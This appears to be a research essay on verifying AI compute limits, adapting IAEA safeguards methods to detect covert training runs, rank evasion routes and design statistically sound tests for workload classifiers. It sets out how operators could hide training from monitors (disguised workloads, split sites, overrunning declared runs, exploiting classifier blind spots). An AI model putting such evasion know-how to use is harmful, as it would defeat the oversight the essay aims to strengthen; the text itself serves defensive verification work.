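Suppose the declared work fills half a machine's capacity and each declared operation takes between 1 and 1.3 units of energy. If the operator uses only 1 unit per declared operation, it has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 units to spare for each operation the machine could perform at full capacity. If each hidden operation takes 0.75 units, that is enough for hidden work equal to 20 per cent of capacity, even if inspectors know exactly how much energy everything else uses. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the maximum is the lower of the two limits.

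On A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put the maximum amount of hidden work at 116 per cent of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical worst case, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. When they gave inspectors much more information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, the maximum fell to 5.9 per cent.

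If the 5.9 per cent figure also held for H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could hide about 5×10^22 operations a day and reach 10^24 in 20 days. The usable amount could be lower, because some of those operations might not be useful for training. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

The IAEA also warns that operators can adjust the unexplained difference in their accounts with entries that inspectors have not verified, such as discarded material or waste. A data centre has similar entries for idle time, failed jobs and maintenance. Inspectors accounting for chip time would need to check these entries as carefully as the work itself.

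A state can fill a gap in its stocks by borrowing plutonium from another plant, but a data centre cannot borrow chip time that someone else has already used.

The IAEA's concealment methods also include no counterpart to disguised work. A dummy fuel assembly replaces a missing one, but nothing is missing from a data centre that trains a forbidden model. The nearest nuclear case is secret irradiation in a declared reactor, which the IAEA treats as misuse, not as a concealment method. Testers therefore cannot derive a list of workload disguises from the IAEA's list.

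### A grid of test classes

A classifier can detect disguised work, and can partly detect training that goes beyond a permitted run and work that is split up. Dividing these three routes in two further ways gives the test classes.

One distinction is between abrupt and protracted diversion. Two weeks is a useful boundary, because a shorter training run is half finished in less than a week. If inspectors need a week to respond, they cannot stop such a run by its halfway point, even if the alarm comes as soon as it starts.

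The other division follows the IAEA's gross, partial and bias defects, which differ in how much material is missing. It sorts cases by the share of the chips' time that goes to undeclared training. The work is wholly altered if that share is at least 90 per cent, partly altered if it is between 10 and 90 per cent, and slightly altered if it is less than 10 per cent. These boundaries are arbitrary, and testers could change them.

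The grid shows an example of each class for a run of about 10^24 FLOP on H100s. The single site has 10,000 chips, as does each of the ten sites. The times do not include any slowdown from the disguise.

| Class | Disguised work at one site | Work split among ten sites | Permitted training as cover at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, wholly altered | 10,000 chips for 3 days | 1,000 chips at each site for 3 days | Impossible |
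| Abrupt, partly altered | Half the time of 10,000 chips for 6 days | Half the time of 1,000 chips at each site for 6 days | 10,000 chips train for 3 days instead of the declared day and a half |
| Abrupt, slightly altered | Impossible | 5 per cent of the time of 10,000 chips at each site for 6 days | 10,000 chips train for 4 hours longer than declared |
| Protracted, wholly altered | 100 chips for 289 days | 10 chips at each site for 289 days | Impossible |
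| Protracted, partly altered | Half the time of 1,000 chips for 58 days | Half the time of 100 chips at each site for 58 days | 100 chips train for 289 days instead of the declared 145 |
| Protracted, slightly altered | 5 per cent of the time of 10,000 chips for 58 days | 5 per cent of the time of 1,000 chips at each site for 58 days | 100 chips train for 17 days longer than declared |

Three of the 18 cells are impossible. To finish in two weeks, a run needs about 2,070 H100s working full time. An operator who uses less than 10 per cent of each chip's time would need more than 20,700 chips, but the single site has only 10,000. This combination would become possible at a larger site or under a lower limit, so testers should recalculate the grid whenever either changes.

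The same cell is possible for split work because the ten sites have 100,000 chips in total, and about 2 per cent of the chips' time would be enough. This assumes that distant sites can train a model together without losing much speed. Harack and colleagues deliberately make this pessimistic assumption and conclude that inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

The other two cells are impossible by the definition of cover. If an operator uses permitted training as cover, it has declared at least some of the training. If it has declared none, the case belongs under disguised work.

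An operator can break the agreement by slightly exceeding the limit on a declared run. A run declared at 9.5×10^23 FLOP needs only another four hours on 10,000 chips to cross the limit, and the resulting model is barely more capable than a permitted one. Governments might reasonably accept a lower probability of detecting this than of detecting a run that nobody declared.

The IAEA may count removing less than a significant quantity as abrupt diversion if the amount removed is a large part of the declared stock. Testers could likewise treat a small site of 500 chips that switches entirely to training as an abrupt case, although it would need 58 days to reach the limit on its own.

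### Can the list be complete?

The main objection to this approach is that a state with good programmers will invent a disguise that nobody has listed. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments support this objection. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises and then improved the classifier, and some of the new disguises at least partly evaded the previous classifier. They ended with 20 families of disguise in six classes.

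Testers can reduce the problem by starting from what training has to do physically instead of from known tricks. With current methods, a large training run has four requirements:

| Requirement | Where inspectors might find evidence |
|---|---|
| Calculate how to change the weights, as well as the model's output | Energy use and processor activity |
| Hold the weights in memory and update them | Memory use and brief changes in power |
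| Combine results from many chips | Network traffic and a regular rhythm in power use |
| Repeat the process until training is complete | Total energy and chip time |

An operator can try to reduce each of these activities, change its timing, spread it over more chips or mask it with other work. That gives 16 broad kinds of alteration, and a new disguise will usually fall under at least one of them. Testers can then check which kinds they have covered in each cell of the grid.

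Five of the six classes that Rahman and Tajdari used fit this scheme. They cover changes to processor use, reductions in memory, imitation of other work, mixtures of training and inference, and distribution of work over several chips. The sixth class consists of attacks by someone who knows how the classifier works. Because this class describes what the cheater knows rather than a change to the training, testers should treat it as a separate condition that could apply to any of the 16 kinds.

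The scheme also helps to find gaps in existing tests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested four disguises on a single chip. It found that the weight update was the most recognisable part of training, and that a disguise that shortened this part was the hardest to detect. But a test on one chip cannot show what happens when an operator disguises the exchange of results between chips.

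The list should still include a class for unforeseen disguises. Similarly, the IAEA aims to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in a country, without relying on a list of what these might be. An independent team that has not seen the list would devise the disguises in this class, and the classifier's developers would not see them before the test.

A held-out strategy test, in which the tester leaves one kind of disguise out of the training data, is an approximation that takes less work. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of their families of disguises in turn. But they designed all the families themselves, so the one left out may resemble the others more than a disguise invented by a rival state would. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a detector that compares a GPU's current with a recording of its declared work. This detector depends less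 on a list of disguises, although an operator could still try to keep the current within the normal variation of honest work.

Some gaps remain. The four requirements describe training as developers do it now, and a method that needed no backward pass would remove much of the extra energy use that classifiers rely on. The grid also treats each route separately, but an operator could do part of a run at a hidden site and disguise the rest. Finally, a result for the unforeseen class is not a detection probability in the IAEA's sense, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the disguises a state might invent, as inspectors can from 200 containers.

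For this reason, an agreement also needs measures that do not depend on how the operator disguises the work. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering alongside technical monitoring. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who knows about a forbidden training run can report it even if its power trace looks like inference. Baker and colleagues note that whether anyone does so depends on how many people the operator has to involve and how loyal they are.

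## Deciding which routes deserve the most testing

The grid has 15 possible test classes, and an operator could alter the training in 16 broad ways within each. That makes 240 combinations, too many to test equally thoroughly. The IAEA has the same difficulty with acquisition paths, and it sets priorities among its technical objectives.

### Priorities and state-specific factors

The IAEA ranks its objectives using considerations that can conflict, such as how many paths each objective covers and how effectively inspectors can address it. For example, every path that starts from irradiated fuel or targets needs reprocessing, so an objective to detect reprocessing covers many paths. But a secret reprocessing plant is among the hardest things to find.

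Cooley and Moran give examples of how priorities change the IAEA's work in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. If a state could build a centrifuge enrichment plant, the IAEA might put more effort into detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas such plants use. It might accept a lower probability of detecting diverted spent fuel in a state where it has already concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities.

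The IAEA adapts its work to each country using six state-specific factors, a list it calls exhaustive. The right-hand column below is a new proposal for AI agreements.

| State-specific factor | What the IAEA considers | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and latest conclusion | What inspectors may check and what they have concluded so far | The limits in force and the inspectors' latest finding |
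| Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Facilities, material, research and trade | Number of chips, size of sites and connections between them |
| The state's own accounting system | National inspections, equipment and quality of records | National audits of data centres |
| Ability to use certain measures | Remote monitoring, unannounced inspections | Whether inspectors can install sensors and receive live readings |
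| Cooperation | Prompt and complete reports, access, visas | Prompt and complete declarations, access |
| Experience in the state | Power cuts, local security, unresolved anomalies | Gaps in readings, earlier false alarms |

Only the first two factors help determine the objectives and their priorities. The other four affect how inspectors carry out the work. Cooley and Moran explain that poor cooperation gives a state no new way to obtain material, so it doesn't change the priorities, although inspectors may have to do more work to meet the same objectives.

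They also warn against relying too much on a state's own inspectors. These inspectors are usually part of the government, so the IAEA has to assume that they would take part in any diversion. The same would apply to a national AI regulator. Its audits could save international inspectors some work but could not replace their own checks.

Cooley and Moran considered scoring states numerically on these factors, but decided that the factors were too general to quantify meaningfully. Researchers at the Jülich research centre have instead assigned numerical values to the acquisition paths.

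### A route planner for acquisition paths

*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes the Jülich method in detail. The method works like a route planner. Each form of nuclear material is a place, and each process that turns one form into another is a road. The four kinds of road are diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, processing in a secret facility, and undeclared import.

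Analysts start with a general map of routes based on the IAEA's Physical Model and remove those that a particular state cannot take. For example, a state without a declared enrichment plant cannot misuse one, but analysts keep secret enrichment on the map for every state.

The analysts then grade each step from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and average the three grades to get the step's weight. A program finds every path from the starting point to weapon-usable material and adds up the weights of the steps in each path to get its length. The shortest path is the most technically attractive. The program also keeps the longer paths, because a state may prefer one of them if inspectors monitor it poorly.

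Averaging the grades can hide an obstacle. A step graded 3 for difficulty and 0 for both time and cost has a weight of 1, the same as a step graded 1 for all three, even though the state may be unable to do the first. Adding the weights can also mislead, because three easy steps may count as much as one very hard step.

Jülich researchers have applied the method to several cases. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tests it on a hypothetical state, and *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Jülich researchers also took part in the arms-control exercise at Ispra, in which a state used its reserves to raise its deployed warheads from 500 to 660.

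Those 160 extra warheads put the state 32 per cent over the limit. Allen and colleagues found that the usual measures for grading such paths needed some reinterpretation. Technical difficulty mattered less, because a state with a weapons industry already knows how to carry out every step, though loading reserve warheads onto bombers would still be simpler than secretly building new ones and putting them on a submarine. Cost would also seldom be decisive, since the state's budget might already cover most of it.

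A state might want to deploy many weapons within days, or it might prefer to build up a hidden stock over years because that is less conspicuous. A scale that always rates faster routes as more attractive would underrate the slower one. It would also underrate slow covert training, where an operator may choose to use 100 chips for 289 days rather than 10,000 chips for three days.

The exercise could not produce a detection probability for the path, because the two imaginary states had not agreed on any verification measures.

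### Combining the chances at each step

If inspectors have an independent chance of detecting each step on a path, they miss the path only if they miss every step. The same calculation applies when a state spreads a diversion over several groups of containers. Suppose a path has three steps, which inspectors detect with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of missing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the chance of detecting the path is 0.96.

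This figure is too high if the same circumstances cause inspectors to miss several steps. Suppose half the operators are skilled at concealment and half are careless. Inspectors detect the three steps with probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 if the operator is skilled, and 0.4, 0.9 and 1 if it is careless. The averages for the three steps are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. But inspectors detect the skilled operator's path 82 per cent of the time and the careless operator's path every time. The average is therefore 91 per cent instead of 96.

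In the extreme case, inspectors detect the two easier-to-hide steps only when they also detect the step that is easiest to detect. The probability of detecting the path is then 90 per cent, and the other two checks add nothing. Two classifiers that both rely on power draw could come close to this extreme, because a disguise that changes the power draw may cause both to miss the workload. A check based on staff interviews is more likely to fail independently of the classifiers.

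The calculation also leaves out when detection happens. Suppose the three steps are obtaining chips, training the model and using it. Inspectors would detect the path 96 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time before the model was finished, because the check most likely to succeed comes when the model is already in use. Under an agreement meant to prevent the model from existing, the tester should count only the steps that inspectors can detect before the model is finished.

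### The state's choice and the inspectors' choice

The Jülich method next weighs each path's appeal to the state against the risk of detection. It models this as a game in which the state either complies with the agreement or chooses a path, and the inspectors choose which technical objectives to pursue.

Success on the most attractive path is worth 1 to the state. Success on any other path is worth d, the length of the most attractive path divided by the length of the chosen one, so a path twice as long is worth 0.5. Getting caught costs the state an amount b. If β is the chance that inspectors miss the path, the state's expected payoff from cheating is:

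dβ − b(1 − β)

Keeping the agreement is worth 0 if there are no false alarms. Rearranging the formula shows that cheating does not pay if the detection probability is at least:

d/(b + d)

When the penalty for getting caught equals the value of success on the most attractive path, b is 1. Inspectors then need a 50 per cent chance of detecting that path, but only 33 per cent for a path twice as long. This is a reason to set lower targets on unattractive paths. An average is a poor guide because it can hide a shortfall on one path. Suppose inspectors detect the first path 60 per cent of the time and the longer one 30 per cent. Their average of 45 per cent is above the average requirement of about 42 per cent, but the longer path is still worth taking because its detection rate is below 33 per cent.

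False alarms raise the required detection probability because they harm a state that keeps the agreement. If a false alarm lowers the state's payoff by 0.5 and happens 10 per cent of the time, inspectors need to detect the most attractive path 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

The model then computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. These strategies often involve some randomness. Suppose inspectors can check only one of the two paths at a time and have a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating on the path they check. If they always check the more attractive path, the state takes the other. But if they choose at random, without the state knowing their choice in advance, and check the more attractive path between 56 and 63 per cent of the time, the state has nothing to gain by cheating on either path.

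Listner and colleagues turn the inspectors' payoff at the equilibrium into a score, from 0 per cent if the state cheats with no chance of detection to 100 per cent if it complies and there are no false alarms. They can then search for the cheapest set of objectives that reaches a given score. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) presents the game as a tool for arms control and disarmament treaties as well.

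The weakest inputs are the detection probabilities for secret facilities and undeclared imports. Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate them:

- **By analogy.** Assume that a full set of measures detects secret facilities 90 per cent of the time, as at declared ones, and that half the measures detect them 45 per cent of the time.
- **From signs of activity.** Use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how likely the activity is when analysts see particular signs.
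- **From history.** Count how often inspectors detected past violations and how often they missed them.
- **From the stages of analysis.** Estimate the errors made in planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on information, then combine them. If analysts miss a violation 10 per cent of the time at each of the five stages, they miss it 41 per cent of the time overall.

Listner and colleagues acknowledge problems with all four approaches. Almost nothing can validate the analogy. Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability that the state is cheating, and fairness would require using the same probability for every state, which they admit hardly reflects reality. Few past violations are known, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. The stages of analysis only replace one unknown probability with five.

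For workload classifiers, the historical method is more promising because testers can create the history themselves, by running disguised training on their own chips and counting how often the classifier misses it. The IAEA cannot build secret enrichment plants to test its detection methods. But such tests would not help inspectors estimate the probabilities for hidden data centres, which would be as uncertain as in the nuclear case.

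### Estimates of completion time

The IAEA uses the time a path would take to determine whether it falls within the five-year limit and, if it does, to help set its priority. According to Nakao, the evaluation group for each state estimates the time needed for each step and then for the whole path.

Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, point out that the results depend on each group's judgment of what the state can do and how quickly it could develop what it lacks. Two groups could therefore set different priorities for similar states. A group whose judgment was as wrong as the past intelligence estimates that Renda and colleagues cite could exclude a path that would take only a year, or waste inspections on one the state could not complete.

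Bias is harder to correct than random error. Analysts who distrust a government may overestimate its abilities, while those who know its industry only from old reports may underestimate them. The IAEA's rule against judging intentions does not prevent bias, because suspicion about a government's intentions can still influence estimates of its abilities.

The IAEA has tried to make path analysis more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that lets every evaluation group analyse paths in a standard way. The tool applies the agency's goals for how well inspectors should cover each path and sets performance targets for detecting individual steps. It then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet those targets. The agency listed this calculation among its top research priorities in 2018.

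Standard software ensures that similar estimates lead to similar plans, but it cannot make the estimates accurate. If every group used the same wrong estimate of how long a secret plant takes to build, their plans would all reflect that error.

Part of the time estimate is much easier for covert training, because once an operator has its chips and software, the length of the run follows from the amount of computation and the speed of the chips. The time needed to develop software that disguises the run is much less certain, so testers should not give a route a low priority merely because they expect that work to take years.

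### Different treatment and the charge of discrimination

Many governments disliked the idea of tailoring inspections to each state. The safeguards lawyer Laura Rockwood calls the response to the IAEA's 2013 report "decidedly vitriolic" and says some states used the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s.

Part of the dispute is about the factors themselves. Deciding that a state cooperates poorly takes more judgment than counting its reactors. Bytchkov and Cooley report that critics have questioned the objectivity of the factors for cooperation and for the state's own accounting system. They add that it is unclear how the agency assesses the factors and applies them to a particular state. Even the state itself cannot see its plan, and no independent body has assessed the plans.

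IAEA staff reply that they follow uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. They say that they base the factors on factual information, that a committee reviews every new plan, and that staff discuss with the state any factors that may affect inspections there. They also say they aim to use effort better within each state, rather than move it between groups of states.

*Developing State Level Approaches under the State Level Concept* (Budlong Sylvester, Boyer and colleagues, 2014) defines equal treatment more specifically. The highest-priority paths would meet the same standard of coverage in every state, and lower-priority paths would have lower targets everywhere. Two states might receive different numbers of inspections because they have different facilities, but they would face a similar risk of detection on paths of equal priority.

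This is a better test of fairness than the number of inspections, which would penalise a state for having more reactors. However, it depends on analysts ranking the paths impartially, and a state cannot check the ranking if it cannot see its plan. The IAEA's reply therefore deals well with the charge that it has different rules for different states, but less well with the charge that its staff may apply the same rules with bias.

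### An illustrative ranking of compute routes

The table applies the Jülich method to six of the seven routes to covert training. It leaves out denied access, which an agreement could treat as a violation in itself. **All the grades and detection probabilities are invented to illustrate the method.** As in the Jülich model, grades run from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive). The grade for time should include the throughput penalty, which is the share of training speed a cheater loses by disguising the work.

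For simplicity, each route counts as a single step, and getting caught costs as much as success on the most attractive route is worth.

| Route | Cost | Time | Skill | Value of success (d) | Chance of detection | Operator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 20% | +0.20 |
| Work split among sites | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 30% | +0.12 |
| Disguised work at one site | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 40% | +0.05 |
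| Unmonitored chips at a declared site | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 50% | −0.20 |
| Permitted training used as cover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 70% | −0.40 |
| False readings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 60% | −0.40 |

Using permitted training as cover is the easiest route, but with these figures it is one of the worst choices for the operator because inspectors usually detect it. A tester who ranked the routes only by cost, time and skill would test it the most. The average detection probability is 45 per cent. If inspectors achieved that on each route, it would deter cheating on all of them except cover. Their detection probability is lower on some routes, so the operator can still expect to gain from cheating on three of them.

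A classifier can help detect two of these three routes, split work and disguised work, so those two deserve the most testing. Inspectors would need to raise the detection probability from 30 to 37.5 per cent for split work and from 40 to 43 per cent for disguised work. They would also need to raise it from 20 to 33 per cent for undeclared sites, which no classifier can do. Until they achieve that by other means, even a perfect classifier would only push the operator towards an undeclared site.

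The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the penalty for getting caught were three times as large, none of the routes would be worthwhile for the operator, although the same three would still rank highest. If better software reduced the skill grade for split work from 3 to 1, that route's payoff would rise to 0.40, making it the operator's best choice by a wide margin.

Testers should therefore give more weight to whether a route stays near the top when the grades change than to small differences in the payoffs. Rival governments could grade the routes separately and give the most tests to any route that either ranks highly. They would not have to agree on every grade, and neither could remove a route from the tests by calling it too difficult.

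### Whether two states should face the same tests

The IAEA has a practical reason to treat states differently, since its inspectors are limited and an extra inspection in one country can mean one fewer in another. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) ask how an inspector with fixed staff, equipment and time should divide them among several independent parties, and how much would be enough to deter every violation.

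This matters less for classifier tests. Once testers have recorded a disguised training run, they can reuse the recording to test any classifier that takes the same readings as input, with little extra work. New chips or sensors would require new recordings, but the kinds of disguise would stay the same.

Differences in skill between states also justify different tests less than they do in the nuclear case. Learning to build an enrichment plant may take a state years, but one that cannot write a good disguise for its workloads may obtain one from someone who can. Leaving difficult disguises out of one state's tests would therefore be risky. It would also draw the complaints of discrimination that the IAEA has faced, probably in a harsher form, because an agreement between rivals depends on each accepting the other's checks.

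Two states should therefore face the same core set of tests, with differences based only on their equipment. For example, a classifier at a site with 500 chips can have a later deadline than one at a site with 10,000, but the same formula would set both deadlines. If one state's sites have unusually fast connections between them, testers could add more cases of work split between sites.

Giving every state exactly the same tests would repeat a mistake of the Safeguards Criteria, which neglected what is particular to each state. Testers could avoid this by adding tests to the common core for individual states, provided they recorded the fact about chips, sites or connections that justified each addition. Poor cooperation would not justify one. If a state sent its readings late, inspectors might need to visit more often, but its operators would have no new ways to disguise a training run.

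## Writing the test cases and the pass mark

Rival governments can share a core set of tests only if they would get the same result from the same classifier. An instruction such as "detect disguised training at a large site" is too vague to ensure this. One laboratory might use a thousand chips and a week of readings, while another might use a single chip and a five-second recording. The IAEA avoids this vagueness by attaching an amount, a deadline and a detection probability to its objectives. A classifier test also needs rules for the people who play the operator, because the result depends on what they know and what they are allowed to do.

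The form of specification below and the filled-in example at the end are new proposals. They combine standard statistics with methods from published studies.

### What a specification has to fix

| Entry | What testers have to decide |
|---|---|
| Violation and amount | Which kind of training counts, on how many chips, and how much computation makes it a violation |
| Deadline | How long after the start of the run an alarm is still useful |
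| Readings | Which sensors report, how often, and for which chips |
| Knowledge | What the red team (the people who play the operator) knows about the classifier |
| Freedom | What the red team may change, and what it must leave alone |
| Largest throughput penalty | How much training speed a disguise may cost before testers exclude it |
| Detection probability | How often the classifier must raise the alarm by the deadline |
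| False alarm probability | How often it may raise the alarm at an honest site |

Small differences in these entries can determine the result. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter that reported twice a second detected nearly all undisguised training within five minutes, while one that reported once a second detected only a third.

It is safest to assume that the operator knows almost everything about the classifier. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the type of meter, but not the random noise in the readings. Rahman and Tajdari gave their red team access to the classifier's internal workings only in the last of five rounds, and call that situation a disaster scenario for governance. It may be normal between rival states, because a state will probably want to examine any software that analyses readings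 from its data centres, if only to check that it does not reveal secrets.

The red team should be free to change the training software, the schedule and the other work on the chips, but not the sensors. The IAEA covers tampering separately, through a vulnerability assessment in which its own staff or outside experts evaluate the security of equipment before the agency authorises its use. Classifier tests can assume true readings only if the sensors have passed a similar assessment.

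### How much a disguise may cost

A classifier should not fail the test for missing a disguise that makes training a hundred times slower, because such a disguise is no threat. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measures the throughput penalty of disguising a workload in training tokens (pieces of text) per second, and reports penalties from 28 to 69 per cent. A run that normally takes 28,900 chip-days would then take between about 40,000 and 94,000.

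A disguise can make the model learn less from training without slowing the training down. Kimpson and colleagues found two such disguises, which needed 93 and 267 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. With the first, an operator who had used 10^24 FLOP would have a model no better than one from an ordinary run of about 5×10^23 FLOP. These figures come from a model with only 30 million weights and may not hold for large ones, but testers should count this loss as well as any loss of speed.

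The largest penalty worth testing depends on how long the operator would wait:

largest penalty = 1 − (time without a disguise / longest acceptable time)

If an operator with 100 H100s is willing to wait two years for a run that normally takes 289 days, it can accept a 60 per cent penalty. With 1,000 chips it could accept 96 per cent, so this limit excludes very little at large sites.

Testers should apply the limit to each combination of disguise and model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives penalties for 16 combinations, and the three that exceed 60 per cent all involve the disguise that was hardest to detect. On a fourth model, the penalty for the same disguise was only 34 per cent, so a tester who dropped the disguise for every model would remove the most dangerous case from the test.

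### How many trials are enough

Ten detections in ten trials show only that the detection probability is at least 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A classifier that detects 74 per cent of runs would detect all ten one time in 20.

Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give the general rule. They worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and wrote for people who test detectors of hidden contraband. If P is the detection probability to be shown and C is the confidence, the smallest number of trials without a miss is:

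n = log(1 − C) / log(P), rounded up

Detecting 29 out of 29 test runs shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that a classifier detects at least 90 per cent of such runs. A classifier that detects exactly 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9^29) of passing this test. With 28 runs, the chance would be slightly over 5 per cent. NASA also uses 29 trials when it tests whether an inspector can reliably find flaws of a given size. Each result applies only to the inspector, method and flaw size tested. Likewise, 29 detections of a run on 1,000 chips do not show that a classifier would detect a run on 100.

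The number of trials needed rises steeply with the detection target. At the same confidence, it takes five trials to show 50 per cent detection, 59 to show 95 per cent and 299 to show 99 per cent. Gilliam and colleagues advise looking for another way to verify performance if the target requires more trials than can be run.

The same rule applies to false alarms, with honest work in place of disguised training. To show a false alarm probability of at most 1 per cent, testers need 299 honest trials without an alarm, and for 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. The honest trials must include permitted work that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference can repeat in a regular cycle, which is the sign their detector uses to identify training.

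A site also needs a single limit on false alarms. If inspectors ran a separate detector for each of the 15 possible test classes and allowed each a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest site could face up to a 15 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Repeated recordings of one model

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of detection stays constant. Repeated recordings of one model are usually not independent. If a classifier recognises a disguised model once, it will probably recognise it again, so the second recording adds little information.

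*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* includes ten recordings of each disguise on each of 17 models. If the 170 recordings of one disguise were independent and a classifier detected them all, the result would show a detection rate of at least 98 per cent. Counting each model once gives 17 detections in 17 trials, which would show a rate of at least 84 per cent. The researchers rightly calculate their margins of error over the models. Even 17 may overstate the number of independent trials, because three of the models are different sizes of Qwen3 and may behave alike.

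Short time windows create the same problem on a larger scale. Rahman and Tajdari cut 1,396 runs into 26,496 overlapping windows, about 19 per run. They kept all the windows from a run together, in either the data used to train the classifier or the data used to test it. Otherwise the classifier could have scored well by recognising a particular run instead of recognising training.

A test of a whole class should therefore use a different model, data and settings in each trial, and several people should write the disguises separately. Repeated recordings of one disguised run can show only how reliably the classifier detects that run when the other work at the site changes.

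### From a time window to a whole run

A classifier judges a few seconds or minutes of readings at a time, but a covert run lasts for days or months. If p is the chance of detection in one window and the misses are independent, the chance of detecting the run in at least one of k windows is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 27 per cent, the rate Kimpson and colleagues found for their hardest disguise in five-minute windows, inspectors would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one detection within an hour.

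False alarms accumulate in the same way. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm probability per window would raise about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. If inspectors tested each of 10,000 chips separately and wanted a total false alarm probability of 1 per cent, they could allow a false alarm probability of only one in a million per chip.

Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the evidence from successive windows. They score each window, find the share p of honest windows that score at least as high, and convert p into a multiplier, 1/(2√p). They then multiply the results together. A typical honest window has a p of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.71, so it lowers the product. A score that only 1 per cent of honest windows reach has a multiplier of 5. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000, which takes five such windows in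 a row. For honest work the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long inspectors watch.

This guarantee depends on the honest windows being independent. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the method raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the limit. A real site might run the same suspicious-looking but permitted job for weeks, so Kimpson and colleagues recommend calibrating the detector on readings from that site.

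Misses are not always independent either. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs with their hardest disguise and kept each run's rhythm and background work the same all day. The method flagged 44 per cent of the runs within an hour and 75 per cent within six hours. In 25 of the 200, the evidence did not grow on average, so the method would not have flagged them however long they ran.

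The IAEA distinguishes two kinds of measurement error that explain this difference. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and tends to cancel out over many repetitions. Systematic error stays the same, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Two classifiers could each detect 90 per cent of windows but make different kinds of error. If the first misses one window in ten at random, it will miss all three windows of a run only one time in a thousand. If the second misreads every window of one run in ten, it will still miss that run after a year.

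Testers should therefore count the runs detected by the deadline, not windows, and separately report any runs in which the evidence never grew. Longer monitoring will not help detect those runs, so inspectors would need a different sensor or another measure.

### Designing for the operator's best choice

A classifier that detects all 29 of 29 different models could still systematically fail on up to one model in ten. An operator that knows which models the classifier misses will train one of them, and may have almost no chance of being caught. Testers therefore have to look for the operator's best choice as well as sample from everything it might do.

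A proposal for monitoring naval reactors shows how to set a threshold against an opponent who can choose its actions. Inspectors may need to confirm that a submarine's reactor is still on board without entering the submarine. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) suggests placing a detector at the submarine's berth. After a reactor shuts down, its fission products keep emitting antineutrinos, particles that pass easily through the hull.

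The strength of the signal would also reveal how much energy the reactor had produced on its last patrol, which navies keep secret. Cogswell and Huber therefore let the host state vary the distance between reactor and detector, for example from 5 to 7.1 metres, without telling the inspectors. But a host that has removed a reactor could use this freedom to confuse the measurement, especially if a second submarine with a working reactor is alongside.

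They choose the threshold so that inspectors wrongly report a missing reactor no more than 5 per cent of the time, even under the least favourable assumption about the distance. They also require a 90 per cent chance of detection when the host makes its best choice. In one example with two submarines, they calculate the detection probability for 64 combinations of the host's choices and the inspectors' assumptions. The average is about 92 per cent, which would meet the target, but the lowest is 4 per cent.

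According to Cogswell and Huber, a detector of about 100 kg is enough for a submarine on its own, but two side by side need one to two tonnes of detector each. They suggest the navy could instead bring each submarine in turn to a separate berth for a few days, where a single larger detector could check the whole fleet.

Testers have similar options if a classifier fails against the best disguise. They can ask for better readings, or the agreement can restrict the operator, for example by requiring permitted training and inference to run on separate chips. The submarine case also shows that secrecy can make detection less likely. If a state insists on less detailed readings to protect its secrets, testers should repeat the tests with those readings.

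For classifiers, this suggests two tests. In the broad test, the red team applies its disguises to many models and searches for the combination of disguise and model that the classifier detects least often. In the worst-case test, testers record that combination again many times, with different permitted work running elsewhere at the site. They need fresh recordings because the low detection rate in the broad test may have been partly due to chance.

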